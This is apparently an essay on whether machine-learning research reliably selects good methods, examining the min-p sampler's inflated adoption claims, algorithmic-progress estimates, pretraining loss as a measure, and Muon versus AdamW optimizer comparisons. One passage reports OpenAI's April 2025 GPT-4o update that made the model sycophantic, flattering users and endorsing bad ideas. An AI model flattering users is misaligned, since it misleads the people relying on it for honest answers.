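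The simulated journals publish a test of a new hypothesis only if the result is positive. Laboratories that publish more start more new laboratories, which inherit their methods with small random changes. Effort therefore declines over the generations, even though nobody cheats. Replication slows the decline but doesn't stop it, even if half of all studies are replications and a failed one penalizes the original laboratory 100 times as much as a publication rewards it. In *Correction to: 'The natural selection of bad science'* (2023), Smaldino and McElreath fixed a coding error that had affected some of the replication runs, and reported that their conclusions still held. They cited an independent rebuild of the model, described in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*. Changing the rewards may help more than replication. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede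 the natural selection* considers, for example, how much prestige negative results would need.

The simulation and the speedrun both work by selection, but the simulated laboratories multiply by publishing, while methods in the speedrun survive by saving time. Machine learning has both kinds of selection. A researcher who compares a new optimizer with a badly tuned baseline is more likely to get a publishable result, so the literature fills up with such papers. The people who pay for training choose from that literature, and they have no reason to keep an optimizer that doesn't reduce the cost. This would explain both Jordan's graveyard of optimizers and the steady improvement of the models.

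Even the speedrun has at times rewarded the wrong thing. Its clock doesn't count the time spent compiling code before training. Up to the 21st record, contestants could use a compiler setting that cut training time by about three seconds but added about 25 minutes of compilation. Jordan eventually banned it on the main track. Anyone paying for the chips by the hour would have had good reason to turn it off for such a short run, even without a ban.

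## The case that adoption and falling loss prove less than they seem to

The argument for field-level selection rests on two observations, that people keep using certain methods and that models keep improving by measures such as loss. Both can happen even if nobody has properly tested a given method. Most of the evidence for this comes from writing on other topics (conference reviewing, the history of training efficiency, a proposed speed limit for AI), so the objections to field-level selection drawn from it here are a reconstruction.

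### Min-p, a method that cost nothing to adopt

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and separate software called the sampler picks one. Basic sampling adjusts the probabilities using a setting called temperature, then draws a token at random according to the adjusted probabilities. Raising the temperature evens out the probabilities, so unlikely tokens come up more often and the text becomes more varied and eventually incoherent. Top-p sampling limits the incoherence by keeping only the most likely tokens that together make up, say, 90% of the probability.

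Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed a cutoff that depends on how confident the model is. If the likeliest token has probability p_max, their sampler, min-p, keeps only tokens with a probability of at least

p_base × p_max

where p_base is usually 0.05 or 0.1. Suppose the five likeliest tokens have probabilities of 80%, 7%, 3%, 2% and 1%. Top-p at 0.9 keeps the first three, whereas min-p at 0.1 sets the cutoff at 8% and keeps only the first. If the likeliest token had a probability of just 10%, the cutoff would fall to 1% and many more tokens would survive. The hope was that users could raise the temperature without getting nonsense.

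The paper reported that min-p beat other samplers on science questions, mathematics, creative writing and human ratings. It also stated that more than 54,000 repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub used min-p, with a combined 1.1 million stars (users' bookmarks). It was the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, which made it an Oral, a distinction for roughly the top 1%. Three of the four reviewers and the area chair praised min-p's adoption, and one reviewer thought it more important than the benchmark results. In effect, the reviewers were using field-level selection to judge the paper.

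The adoption figures were wrong. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, added up the stars of eight leading language-model repositories and got only 453,000. When they asked where the numbers came from, the original team explained that it had searched GitHub for "min-p", which matched a lot of unrelated code, and withdrew both figures. (The critique's abstract gives the number of repositories as 49,000, but the passage it quotes and the original team's own correction both have 54,000.)

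The revised paper lists 12 projects that offer min-p, with 668,000 stars between them. Those stars are for whole projects, and most of their users may never touch the setting. Nguyen and colleagues looked for direct usage data but found that many providers don't collect or disclose it. A stricter search found more than 13,000 code files that seem to set min-p alongside other sampling options. So many people have put min-p in their code, but nobody knows how many compared results with and without it.

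### What the re-test found

The critics re-tested the samplers on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, using nine small models in two versions each. They tried 31 temperatures and, for every sampler except the basic one, six further settings. Including a second round with a different prompt format, this took about 6,000 GPU-hours. The best of 60 attempts will usually beat the best of six by luck alone, so they compared the samplers at equal numbers of attempts. For each N from 1 to 100, they drew N settings at random for each sampler and noted the best score, repeating this 150 times. Min-p was level with the others or slightly behind, except in the second round, where it came out ahead for two of 12 models. In the original paper's creative-writing test, min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p and ten times as much as basic sampling.

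The human ratings are less one-sided than the critics suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the original analysis had left out the scores for basic sampling, a third of the data. Participants had rated stories in two conditions, one with settings meant to give more variety. The critics ran 12 comparisons using only that condition, partly because the original team had called the other one experimental. Min-p was statistically significantly better in five, but in only one after they corrected for the number of tests. Schaeffer (2026), in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, summarises this as only five of the 12 comparisons favouring min-p, but min-p had the higher average in all 12.

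Even so, 12 out of 12 is weaker evidence than it sounds. Every participant rated the same three stories for each combination of settings, so one unusually good story could skew several comparisons. The ratings were also noisy. At normal temperature, basic sampling averaged 7.55 for quality in one set of ratings and 7.96 in another, a much larger difference than min-p's lead of 0.06 over it.

Nguyen and colleagues defend comparing the samplers at the same temperature because users often pick a temperature first and then need a sampler that works well at that temperature. At a temperature of 1.5, their model solved 18.4% of the mathematics problems with min-p and 0.7% with top-p. They also cite outside evaluations that broadly agree with theirs.

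But the same model solved about 35% with either sampler at a temperature of 0.7, so lowering the temperature is the better way to get correct answers. On the four-option science questions, where guessing would score 25%, min-p scored 24.6% at a temperature of 3 and top-p scored 0.5%. Min-p apparently keeps the text coherent enough to contain an answer, but the answer is no better than a guess. That coherence could still help someone writing fiction, and the critics accept that there is weak evidence of a benefit at high temperatures. They also stress that their conclusions cover only the original paper's evidence and their own tests with its code.

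Other researchers had meanwhile built on the method. Schaeffer says a labmate spent three months trying to improve on min-p before realising that uneven tuning could make almost any sampler look best. *Artificial Hivemind*, a prize-winning NeurIPS 2025 paper, used min-p to test whether a sampler designed for diversity would stop models giving such similar answers. With min-p, 81% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.7, and the paper concluded that developers would have to change how they train models. Schaeffer objects that nobody had shown that min-p increases diversity. The measurement stands, but it is weak evidence of what a better sampler could do. An ICLR 2026 Oral on another sampler, p-less, then used min-p as one of its main baselines. Schaeffer reports that in one of that paper's wider sweeps, the older top-p sampler scored 0.264 and p-less scored 0.267.

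### Why a free option is a poor test

A defender of field-level selection can reply that min-p never went through the filter. Adding it to a library takes a few dozen lines of code, and a user can try it by changing one number. If it has no effect, the user loses nothing and has no reason to remove it. A company that switches optimizers for a $100 million training run has much more to lose, and it will see within days if the loss is higher than expected.

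This reply seems right, but it means that whether wide use is evidence depends on what adopters would have lost if the method had failed, and whether they would have noticed. Stars, downloads and inclusion in a library show almost nothing about either. Much of min-p's adoption came before the paper. Baker had the idea and shared it with hobbyists, who spread it. The adoption figures would look the same whether they found it useful for stories at high temperatures or it just seemed sensible and harmless.

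The high cost of a training run doesn't always show that every component works, either. A company that spends $100 million on a run risks a lot of money on the finished model, but it may risk little on any one component, because a component that does nothing may add very little to the bill.

### A training run tests many changes at once

Developers usually change many things between one large model and the next. If the new model is better, they have good evidence that the combination of changes works, but much less evidence about each change. Researchers measure such improvements as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach some level of performance divided by the compute the new method needs. A method that reaches the same loss with half the compute has a gain of 2. The gain may be different for small and large runs.

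Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated an earlier estimate that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small transformer, changed one component at a time, and measured the compute needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. They also compared the transformer with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time while updating a running memory. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9.

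The separate gains overlap, so they can't be multiplied. In an invented example, changes A and B both make training more stable. Either one doubles the efficiency of the old design, but together they make it only 2.2 times as efficient because they solve much the same problem. A researcher who adds A to the old design will report a gain of 2, while one who removes A from the design that has both will report a gain of 1.1. Both results are correct and would reproduce. Someone who already uses B and reads only the first result will expect adding A to halve the cost of training, but it will save about 9%.

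The gains also depend on scale. The 7.9 figure applies at a loss of 5.3, which small models reach with little compute. At a loss of 4.4 the gap between the two designs was 29-fold, and at 2017 compute budgets it would be about 77-fold. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 2023 budgets and get a total gain of about 3,360-fold, well short of 22,000. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from two changes: the replacement of LSTMs by transformers, and a new rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text.

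These figures are extrapolated far beyond the models tested, none of which had more than 29 million weights. The team acknowledges that better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. But if the general pattern is right, small trials badly understate the benefits of some of the most valuable methods.

The same study gives a reason to doubt that falling loss proves the field keeps choosing well. Suppose a company trains a new model every year with the same method, a transformer that uses only part of its network for each token, and spends more on compute each time. The method's efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. Loss would keep falling whichever baseline is used. In principle, then, the field could have made one excellent choice in 2017, bought more chips every year since, and produced much of the progress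 that people credit to a long series of good choices.

More recent evidence makes that unlikely to be the full explanation. IT之家 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the same disclosure, attributes more of the progress to better algorithms than to raw compute. Some of that progress probably came from data and reinforcement learning, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test, and their study stops at 2023. But the progress does mean that developers have kept finding methods that work.

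### Why builders can live without the credit

A company training a model needs the whole combination to work, but it doesn't need to know which part caused the improvement. When it tests one change against its current design, as Hugging Face does, it measures what the change adds to everything already there. In the example above, a company already using B would measure a gain of 1.1 from A, and it needs that number for its decision, not the 2 in the paper.

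Useless and even slightly harmful changes can still survive. If one change has a gain of 1.5 and another has a gain of 0.95, a company that introduces them together sees an improvement of about 43% (assuming the gains multiply) and may keep both. The company loses only a few percent. The harm is greater for outsiders who read a successful model's recipe to decide what to copy. They may credit every change for the model's success, then work for months to improve one that did nothing.

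### When the score rises and the model gets worse

Selection also fails when people select by the wrong measure. In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised that one of them, Maverick, had a high rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The rating put Maverick in second place. But Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. The website's operators said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. When they tested the public version, it ranked around 32nd.

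The same month, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company said it had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had probably made the model more sycophantic. Automated evaluations had looked good, and users in a small trial had seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test specifically for sycophancy and released the update.

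Loss doesn't depend on anyone's approval, but it can still be the wrong measure. In a November 2026 post for OpenAI, Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the sharing of data but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The figures below, reported by IT之家, show the mismatch between loss and Anthropic's internal capability index.

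| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering, and that gain doesn't show up in pretraining loss. A cap on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the stronger model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

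Kaplan was arguing about limits on AI development, but the figures also matter for how a field selects methods. A field that kept only methods that lower pretraining loss would have thrown out the ones behind o1 and o3. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on OpenAI's curve, thezvi notes that pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved enormously during that time, so most of the evidence that led the company to keep its new training methods can't have been falling pretraining loss.

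Kaplan also warned that loss is easy to game. For instance, a developer could train on more text that resembles the test text. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, and Pachocki cautions that this loss is a poor guide to the abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what those models trained on.

Loss is also an average per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, for a total of 225. Another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.10, for a total of 220. The second model predicts the passage slightly better but has a worse average loss. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 base model directly with OpenAI's only because it used the same tokenizer and test text. Its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring loss per byte of text instead.

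Loss is still useful evidence. Of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, neither of which had the reasoning training of o1 and o3, the one with the lower loss scored ten points higher. Pachocki argues that pretraining creates abilities that later training draws out. GPT-4 was already good at working through problems step by step, which motivated OpenAI to build reasoning models. When an internal model reached a loss of about 0.76, it began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. thezvi accepts that loss and ability improve together but questions how much of the connection is causal, since nearly everything about these models has been improving at once.

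### Users eventually notice

A bad measure can mislead a company for a while, but customers who use its model for real work can notice the problem. Anyone could download Llama 4 and see that it didn't match its rating. ChatGPT's users complained about the flattery almost immediately, although the update had passed OpenAI's tests. This kind of correction works even if nobody chose the right measure in advance.

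This only works if the people using the model can see the fault, and the ChatGPT case shows how difficult that can be. Users' ratings had helped cause the problem, because users approved of individual flattering answers but disliked the model that resulted. They also remembered the previous version clearly, and might have complained less if the same change had come in small steps over a year. Capabilities are easier to judge. A programmer can usually tell whether the code runs, whatever the model's rating, and will switch to a competitor if it keeps failing.

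### What is left of the argument

The min-p case undermines the inference that a popular method is a good one, but not the claim that people test a method seriously when they have a lot to lose and can see whether it failed. Bundled changes weaken the conclusion that the methods still in use mostly work. We can still conclude that a design works as a whole if it has succeeded in several expensive runs, and that most of its parts are probably at least harmless at the scale where companies use them. The cases of misleading scores count against the premise that anyone can simply measure a capabilities gain. That premise holds up better when developers use several measures that would fail in different ways, and when users can see for themselves whether the model does what they want.

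## Does the filter pick the right methods? Optimizers and architecture changes

The optimizer Muon is the best-documented test of whether the field picks good methods. Its inventors claimed a gain that anyone could measure, and several companies then relied on it for very expensive training runs. Other researchers have since compared it with a well-tuned AdamW, so we can judge the companies' choice.

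### How AdamW and Muon change a matrix

After each batch of training text, the software calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would change the loss. The optimizer turns gradients into actual changes to the weights. AdamW and Muon both start by averaging the gradient G over recent batches, which gives the momentum M:

M ← βM + (1 − β)G

With β = 0.9, a typical value, the newest batch counts for a tenth of the average. Both optimizers usually also apply weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

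They differ in how they use M. AdamW handles each weight separately, dividing its momentum by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient, so weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones. Muon handles the whole matrix, replacing M = USVᵀ with roughly UVᵀ so that all directions of change are about equally strong. The NVIDIA study *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) points out that AdamW ignores correlations between the rows and columns of a matrix.

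Suppose M has the rows (6, 4) and (4, 6). Its strength is 10 in the direction where both inputs rise together, and 2 in the direction where one rises and the other falls. Without averaging over time, AdamW would divide each entry by its own size, making both rows (1, 1). The strengths would then be 2 and 0, so the weaker direction would disappear. Muon would produce the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a strength of 1 in both directions. In real training, averaging makes the difference between the two methods smaller.

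### From a speedrun to models with trillions of weights

According to the record table in *Modded-NanoGPT*, Muon set its first record on 4 October 2024, when training time fell from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. That is a speedup of about 26%, less than Jordan's figure of 35%, but improvements to Muon brought the time down to 22.3 minutes a week later.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, then tried Muon on larger models. In early 2025 it reported that, to work at that size, Muon needed weight decay and an adjustment to how far each matrix moves. Moonshot claimed that with both changes, Muon needed only about half of AdamW's compute. It later used a variant of Muon for Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike (a sudden jump in loss that can ruin a run). The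 guide lists Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 as also using Muon.

It also lists DeepSeek-V4, and DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), confirms that the company used Muon. The larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion weights and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek credits Muon with faster and more stable training. But V4 also introduced a new attention design and new connections between layers, so the finished model's quality is weak evidence of how much Muon helped. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, with 2.8 trillion weights, also uses Muon.

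Interest in Muon now extends beyond China and academia. *On MUON optimization* (Do, Dereich and Jentzen, 2026) reports that the highest-scoring models with a publicly known optimizer all use AdamW, Muon or a variant of Muon, and that Muon and its variants are heavily overrepresented. The count excludes models whose developers keep the optimizer secret.

Moonshot's success partly depended on luck. Muon needs each matrix whole, but large training systems split matrices across many chips. *Dion3* (2026), which aims to make this kind of optimizer more efficient and flexible, explains that older versions of two common software packages happened to leave most matrices whole. Kimi's design also kept most matrices small. Newer versions of the software no longer leave most matrices whole. A company with larger matrices or different software might have rejected Muon as too slow, and could have been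 right to do so for its own systems.

The companies also didn't wait for a theory. In August 2026 Do and colleagues proved that on some simple problems Muon never converges to the right answer, at almost any batch size. With a single weight, UVᵀ is either +1 or −1, so nine small gradients in one direction outweigh one large gradient in the other, and skewed data can leave the weight at the wrong value. But they also proved that, under suitable conditions, the average squared error is at most a constant times (1/B + γ), where B is the batch size and γ the step size. Companies use batches of millions of tokens, so this flaw may hardly matter to them.

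### What careful tuning leaves of the gain

Two groups released large comparisons of optimizers in September 2025. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, since revised, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. They tuned each optimizer by changing one setting at a time, keeping any change that clearly lowered the loss, and repeating this until no change helped. For the larger models, they re-tuned only the settings that had mattered most.

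Wen and colleagues found that many earlier papers had used a poor baseline, AdamW with settings from GPT-3. On a model with 100 million weights, correcting the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimizer that was no better than AdamW could therefore have appeared twice as fast if it had a good learning rate. They list ten optimizers with published claims of a speed-up over AdamW. The claimed speed-up was a factor of 2 for eight of them, 3 for one, and 1.4 for SOAP, another optimizer that works on whole matrices.

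Wen and colleagues tested no optimizer with a speed-up above 1.4 over the tuned AdamW baseline, meaning that AdamW would need at most 1.4 times as much text to reach the same loss. SOAP's inventors had tuned their baseline separately, and their claimed speed-up was closest to the measured one. Sophia, one of the optimizers with a claimed speed-up of 2, gave no significant gain on models below 500 million weights. The fastest optimizers, including Muon and SOAP, all worked on whole matrices.

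Muon's speedup over AdamW shrank as the models grew. At 1.2 billion weights, the speedup was only about 1.1 times, and the model trained with Muon did no better on benchmarks than the one trained with AdamW, averaging 66.98 against 67.15. Wen and colleagues predicted from these trends that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW on a model with 7 billion weights and 20 training tokens per weight.

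The other comparison had different winners. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained 2,900 models with up to 720 million weights. AdEMAMix and MARS, two optimizers that adapt AdamW's approach, did best at the largest size. Pagliardini co-invented AdEMAMix, but the group tuned all the methods extensively and released its code. The original Muon did much worse than the version with weight decay, and lost to AdamW when batches were small. AdamW also caught up with the weight-decay version as small-batch training went on longer.

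In December 2025, a third group, Qiu, Chen and colleagues, tested Muon on models with 190 million to 1.4 billion weights in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. Muon, SOAP and the older optimizer Shampoo were all about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW at every size when the settings were adjusted correctly for model size. When the settings stayed fixed, the advantage quickly disappeared.

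### How small errors become large disagreements

A small change in loss corresponds to a large change in compute, which makes these comparisons very sensitive. Loss falls roughly as C^−α, where C is compute and α may be as low as 0.05. For small changes,

change in C (%) ≈ change in loss (%) / α

so a 2% difference in loss is worth about 40% in compute, as Qiu and colleagues note. On the same assumption, the whole gap between a speed-up of 1.4 and one of 1.1 comes from a difference of about 1.2% in loss. A slightly wrong learning rate can easily cost that much.

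How the right settings change with model size also depends on the optimizer. According to Qiu and colleagues, when a model's layers get wider, AdamW's learning rate for the hidden layers should fall in proportion, while Muon's should stay the same. If a model is made eight times as wide, applying AdamW's rule to Muon will therefore make the learning rate eight times too small. When Qiu and colleagues scaled Muon's learning rate and weight decay by a rule that suits AdamW, Muon's advantage at 1.4 billion weights fell below 1.1.

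Wen and colleagues didn't make that mistake, because they fitted a separate curve for Muon's learning rate and used it to choose the rate for the model with 1.2 billion weights. But the learning rate was the only Muon setting they re-tuned as the models grew, and Qiu and colleagues found that adjusting weight decay also mattered a lot. Wen and colleagues ran a full search at 1.2 billion weights to check their extrapolated settings for AdamW, but not for any other optimizer. Imperfect settings for Muon may therefore explain part of the decline, though neither study proves it.

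Batch size explains more of the conflict with Semenov and colleagues, who did much of their tuning with batches of 16,000 to 131,000 tokens. Small batches give noisy gradients, and both AdEMAMix and MARS reduce that noise. Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000 tokens, where reducing noise helps less. They also found that models with 520 million weights did best at learning rates of 0.004 to 0.008, while Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.002 for their larger models.

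Xin shows how comparing optimizers at the same settings can create a false gain. Xin tested a variant of Muon that weakens weight decay as the learning rate falls. With the same settings for both versions, the variant appeared to reduce compute by a factor of 1.52. With each version tuned, the factor was only 1.03. The shared setting applied too much weight decay, which harmed ordinary Muon more because the variant applies less decay over a run. The small remaining gain in loss grew with model size, the opposite of the trend that Wen and colleagues found for Muon itself. However, the largest of these models used only 15 million weights per token.

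### Larger models and larger batches

In the NVIDIA study, Khona and colleagues tested Muon much closer to the scale at which companies use it. One model had 30 billion weights, used 3 billion of them for each token, and trained on 3 trillion tokens. Another had 72 billion weights, used 8 billion per token, and trained on 1 trillion. Muon reached a lower training loss than AdamW on both models. In NVIDIA's other experiments, SOAP also reached a lower training loss than AdamW.

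The benchmark results were less clear. On the smaller model, with equal batch sizes, Muon averaged 82.5 on mathematics against AdamW's 79.7, and the two were level on coding. On the larger model Muon led on coding, 63.5 to 59.0, but trailed on mathematics, 80.8 to 84.0. The larger Muon run also used batches twice as big and built up to them gradually, so the optimizer wasn't the only difference.

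NVIDIA also did not tune the learning rate separately for each optimizer. It used a shortcut from Moonshot that gives Muon's updates the same average size as AdamW's. Qiu and colleagues consider this shortcut incorrect, but it probably hurt Muon's results more than AdamW's, because AdamW already had a working recipe.

NVIDIA's main new evidence is that Muon and SOAP stayed stable with very large batches, of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse. A larger batch lets more chips work on the same step, so a company can finish its training run sooner, which may be worth more to it than the saving in compute. Experiments with small batches can't show this benefit.

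| Study | Largest model (weights) | Tokens per batch | Muon compared with AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 1.2 billion | at least 0.4 million | up to 1.4 times as fast, falling to 1.1 |
| Semenov and colleagues | 720 million | 0.016 to 2 million | ahead in short runs if it has weight decay; AdamW catches up in longer small-batch runs |
| Qiu and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 0.12 million | about 1.4 times as efficient at every size |
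| Khona and colleagues | 72 billion (8 billion per token) | 25 to 100 million | lower training loss; mixed benchmarks |

The prediction that Muon would fall behind at 7 billion weights now looks doubtful. For *AdamW or Muon?*, the independent blogger lucaslingle trained models with 4.7 billion weights on about 100 billion tokens, close to the 20 tokens per weight that the prediction assumed. Muon beat AdamW by a respectable margin in roughly the same training time. This was a single comparison at a somewhat smaller size, but it agrees with NVIDIA's result.

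### When a lower loss isn't a saving

Most of these comparisons count tokens or the arithmetic of running the model, and leave out the time the optimizer takes. Jordan and colleagues estimated Muon's extra arithmetic as at most Tm/B of the total, where T is the number of rounds in Muon's approximation, m is the width of the model and B is the number of tokens per batch. For the speedrun at the time, this limit was 5 × 768 / 524,288, or 0.7%. With a batch of 16,384 tokens, it would be 23%. The formula leaves out the time chips spend sending matrices to one another.

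In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), a benchmark on small models, Muon beat AdamW in every comparison that gave both optimizers the same data. But Muon's standard code took up more than half of the training time, and AdamW won on language when the researchers compared them by wall-clock time. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes the same problem in diffusion models with 1.3 to 15 billion weights. At every size, Muon had the lower loss after the same number of steps, but AdamW reached intermediate losses in less time. NVIDIA's study describes software that reduces this delay, but a company without such software may gain nothing by switching to Muon.

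Pretraining loss could also have led companies to the wrong optimizer. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that had been pretrained with Muon or AdamW. The Muon models ended up better when there was little pretraining data, but the AdamW models ended up better when there was enough. In larger models, this reversal came at a lower ratio of tokens to weights. They attribute it to the margin between a model's score for the right answer and its scores for wrong ones, relative to the spread among the wrong scores. A larger margin makes fine-tuning less likely to replace the right answer with a wrong one. Muon models had the larger margin with little pretraining data, and AdamW models had it with a lot.

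Companies train on a lot of data, so this objection is serious if the pattern holds at their scale. DeepSeek-V4, which was trained with Muon, is about as good as the leading open models after post-training, so Muon evidently didn't ruin it. It might still have been slightly better with AdamW.

### Right about the direction, wrong about the size

The evidence favours Muon at the large batch sizes companies use, so they seem to have been right that it lowers pretraining loss. But the three controlled comparisons of small models don't support the advertised factor-of-two gain, and their results differ on whether the gain stays near 1.4 or shrinks towards 1.1.

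A company may not need to know the exact size of a speed-up to decide whether to switch methods. On a $100 million run, a speed-up of 2 would save $50 million, while 1.4 would save about $29 million and 1.1 about $9 million. If switching costs $2 million, it is worth doing in all three cases. But someone using published speed-ups to forecast AI progress would get very different answers depending on which of these figures they used.

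The companies were also ahead of the published evidence. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 before the two big comparisons came out, and DeepSeek released V4 with Muon after Wen and colleagues predicted the gain would vanish. One would expect this if companies rely more on their own tests than on papers. DeepSeek may also have partly imitated Moonshot, since it cites Moonshot's work.

It is less certain whether Muon is the best available choice. Wen and colleagues found that SOAP overtook it when models trained on a lot of text for their size, and an improved SOAP did slightly better than Muon in NVIDIA's experiments. But SOAP needs much more memory than AdamW, while Muon needs less. Standard SOAP also failed on an 8-billion-weight model until NVIDIA changed how it used recent gradients. A company could reasonably prefer Muon because it is simpler, even if its loss is slightly higher.

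### Good ideas in versions that didn't work

The early relatives of Muon lacked parts that Muon depends on, which weakens the case for counting them as false negatives. Carlson and colleagues designed theirs mainly for restricted Boltzmann machines (an older kind of neural network), though they also tried a hybrid method on ordinary networks. They used no momentum, which Jordan and colleagues find necessary for the best results. Tuddenham and colleagues added momentum, but they evened out each gradient before averaging, whereas Muon does so afterwards, and their method did worse than an older optimizer in their own tests.

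So the filter was probably right about the methods as published. But it did nothing to get the underlying idea fixed, and researchers get little credit for repairing someone else's failure. It is hard to estimate how much the delay mattered, because nobody knows whether a repaired version would have helped the networks of 2015.

Shampoo, from 2018, is a better candidate for a false negative. It multiplies the gradient on both sides by matrices that it builds from past gradients. Without the averaging over time, its update is

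(GGᵀ)^(−1/4) G (GᵀG)^(−1/4) = U S^(−1/2) S S^(−1/2) Vᵀ = UVᵀ

which is Muon's update without momentum. The original version was slow for wide layers and could be unstable. Qiu and colleagues therefore split the matrices into blocks and borrowed the size of each step from Adam, AdamW's close relative, and both of these repairs existed by 2020. With them and the right settings, Shampoo gained about as much over AdamW as Muon did. With unscaled settings its advantage quickly vanished in larger models, so a company that tested it carelessly would have concluded that it didn't scale.

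The field may have neglected an even simpler change. Nesterov AdamW combines AdamW with a 2016 idea for estimating the gradient slightly ahead. In tests by Wen and colleagues, it did about as well as Muon at 1.2 billion weights without needing Muon's operations on whole matrices, yet plain AdamW remained the standard.

The field could have lost Muon in the same way. A company that had tried the original version, without weight decay, on a long run might well have given up on it. Bad settings also hurt Muon's results more. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* found that picking one of the tested settings at random gave results that were on average 13.66% short of the best with Muon, but only 7.52% short with AdamW. Someone who gives Muon a quick trial is therefore more likely to reject it unfairly. It survived partly because Moonshot adapted it.

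### Changes to the transformer

Researchers have also proposed many changes to the transformer itself. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang and colleagues at Google built dozens of these changes into one shared codebase and compared them on the same tasks. Most made no meaningful difference. The ones that helped were mostly either small changes or ones developed in that same codebase, so the team suspected that many published gains depended on details of the original code.

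The study broadly supports the filter, since few of the changes had come into wide use by then. Two that did help were SwiGLU, which changes the calculation inside a layer, and RMSNorm, a simpler way to keep a layer's numbers in a reasonable range. Both have since become common in language models, and Semenov and colleagues use them as standard components, together with RoPE, a way of encoding word order that appeared shortly after the study. Designers could have read the study before choosing these components, so their later adoption isn't fully independent evidence. The study also kept the training settings largely fixed, so some changes may have failed because they needed different settings.

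More recently, Hyper-Connections went from rejection to repair much faster than the early relatives of Muon did. A transformer normally has residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. Hyper-Connections widen this path into several parallel streams, X, and let the model learn how to mix them:

X_next = BX + C·F(AX)

Here F is the layer, A selects its input, C distributes its output and B mixes the streams. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the method as promising but often unstable in models with many layers. For example, if B enlarged the signal by 10% at each of 60 layers, the signal would grow about 300-fold.

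DeepSeek fixed this by requiring the entries of B to be non-negative and each row and column to add up to 1. A matrix like that can't enlarge the signal, and neither can a product of such matrices across any number of layers. The software enforces the rule by rescaling the columns and rows 20 times. The 1.6-trillion-weight model uses the repaired method.

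## What laboratories test and do not publish

Moonshot used Muon to train Kimi K2 before the large published comparisons of optimizers came out, so it must have relied mainly on its own tests. Other laboratories run such tests too. Magnusson (2025), of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), wrote in announcing the DataDecide project that every AI laboratory trains many small models behind the scenes while it develops its large ones. The argument for field-level selection depends heavily on these private tests, because laboratories use them to decide which published methods to include in expensive training runs. Outsiders know roughly how laboratories run the tests but much less about how well the tests work.

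### How an idea reaches a big run

Sholto Douglas gave one of the few first-hand accounts in a 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, when he was working on Google's Gemini models. He said researchers have long lists of ideas, and the hard part is choosing which to pursue. They test an idea on models of several sizes and spend a surprising amount of effort working out what went wrong. They also fit a curve to the smaller models' losses and extend it to the size they want to build. But they never know whether the trend will hold, and some changes that help small models hurt large ones.

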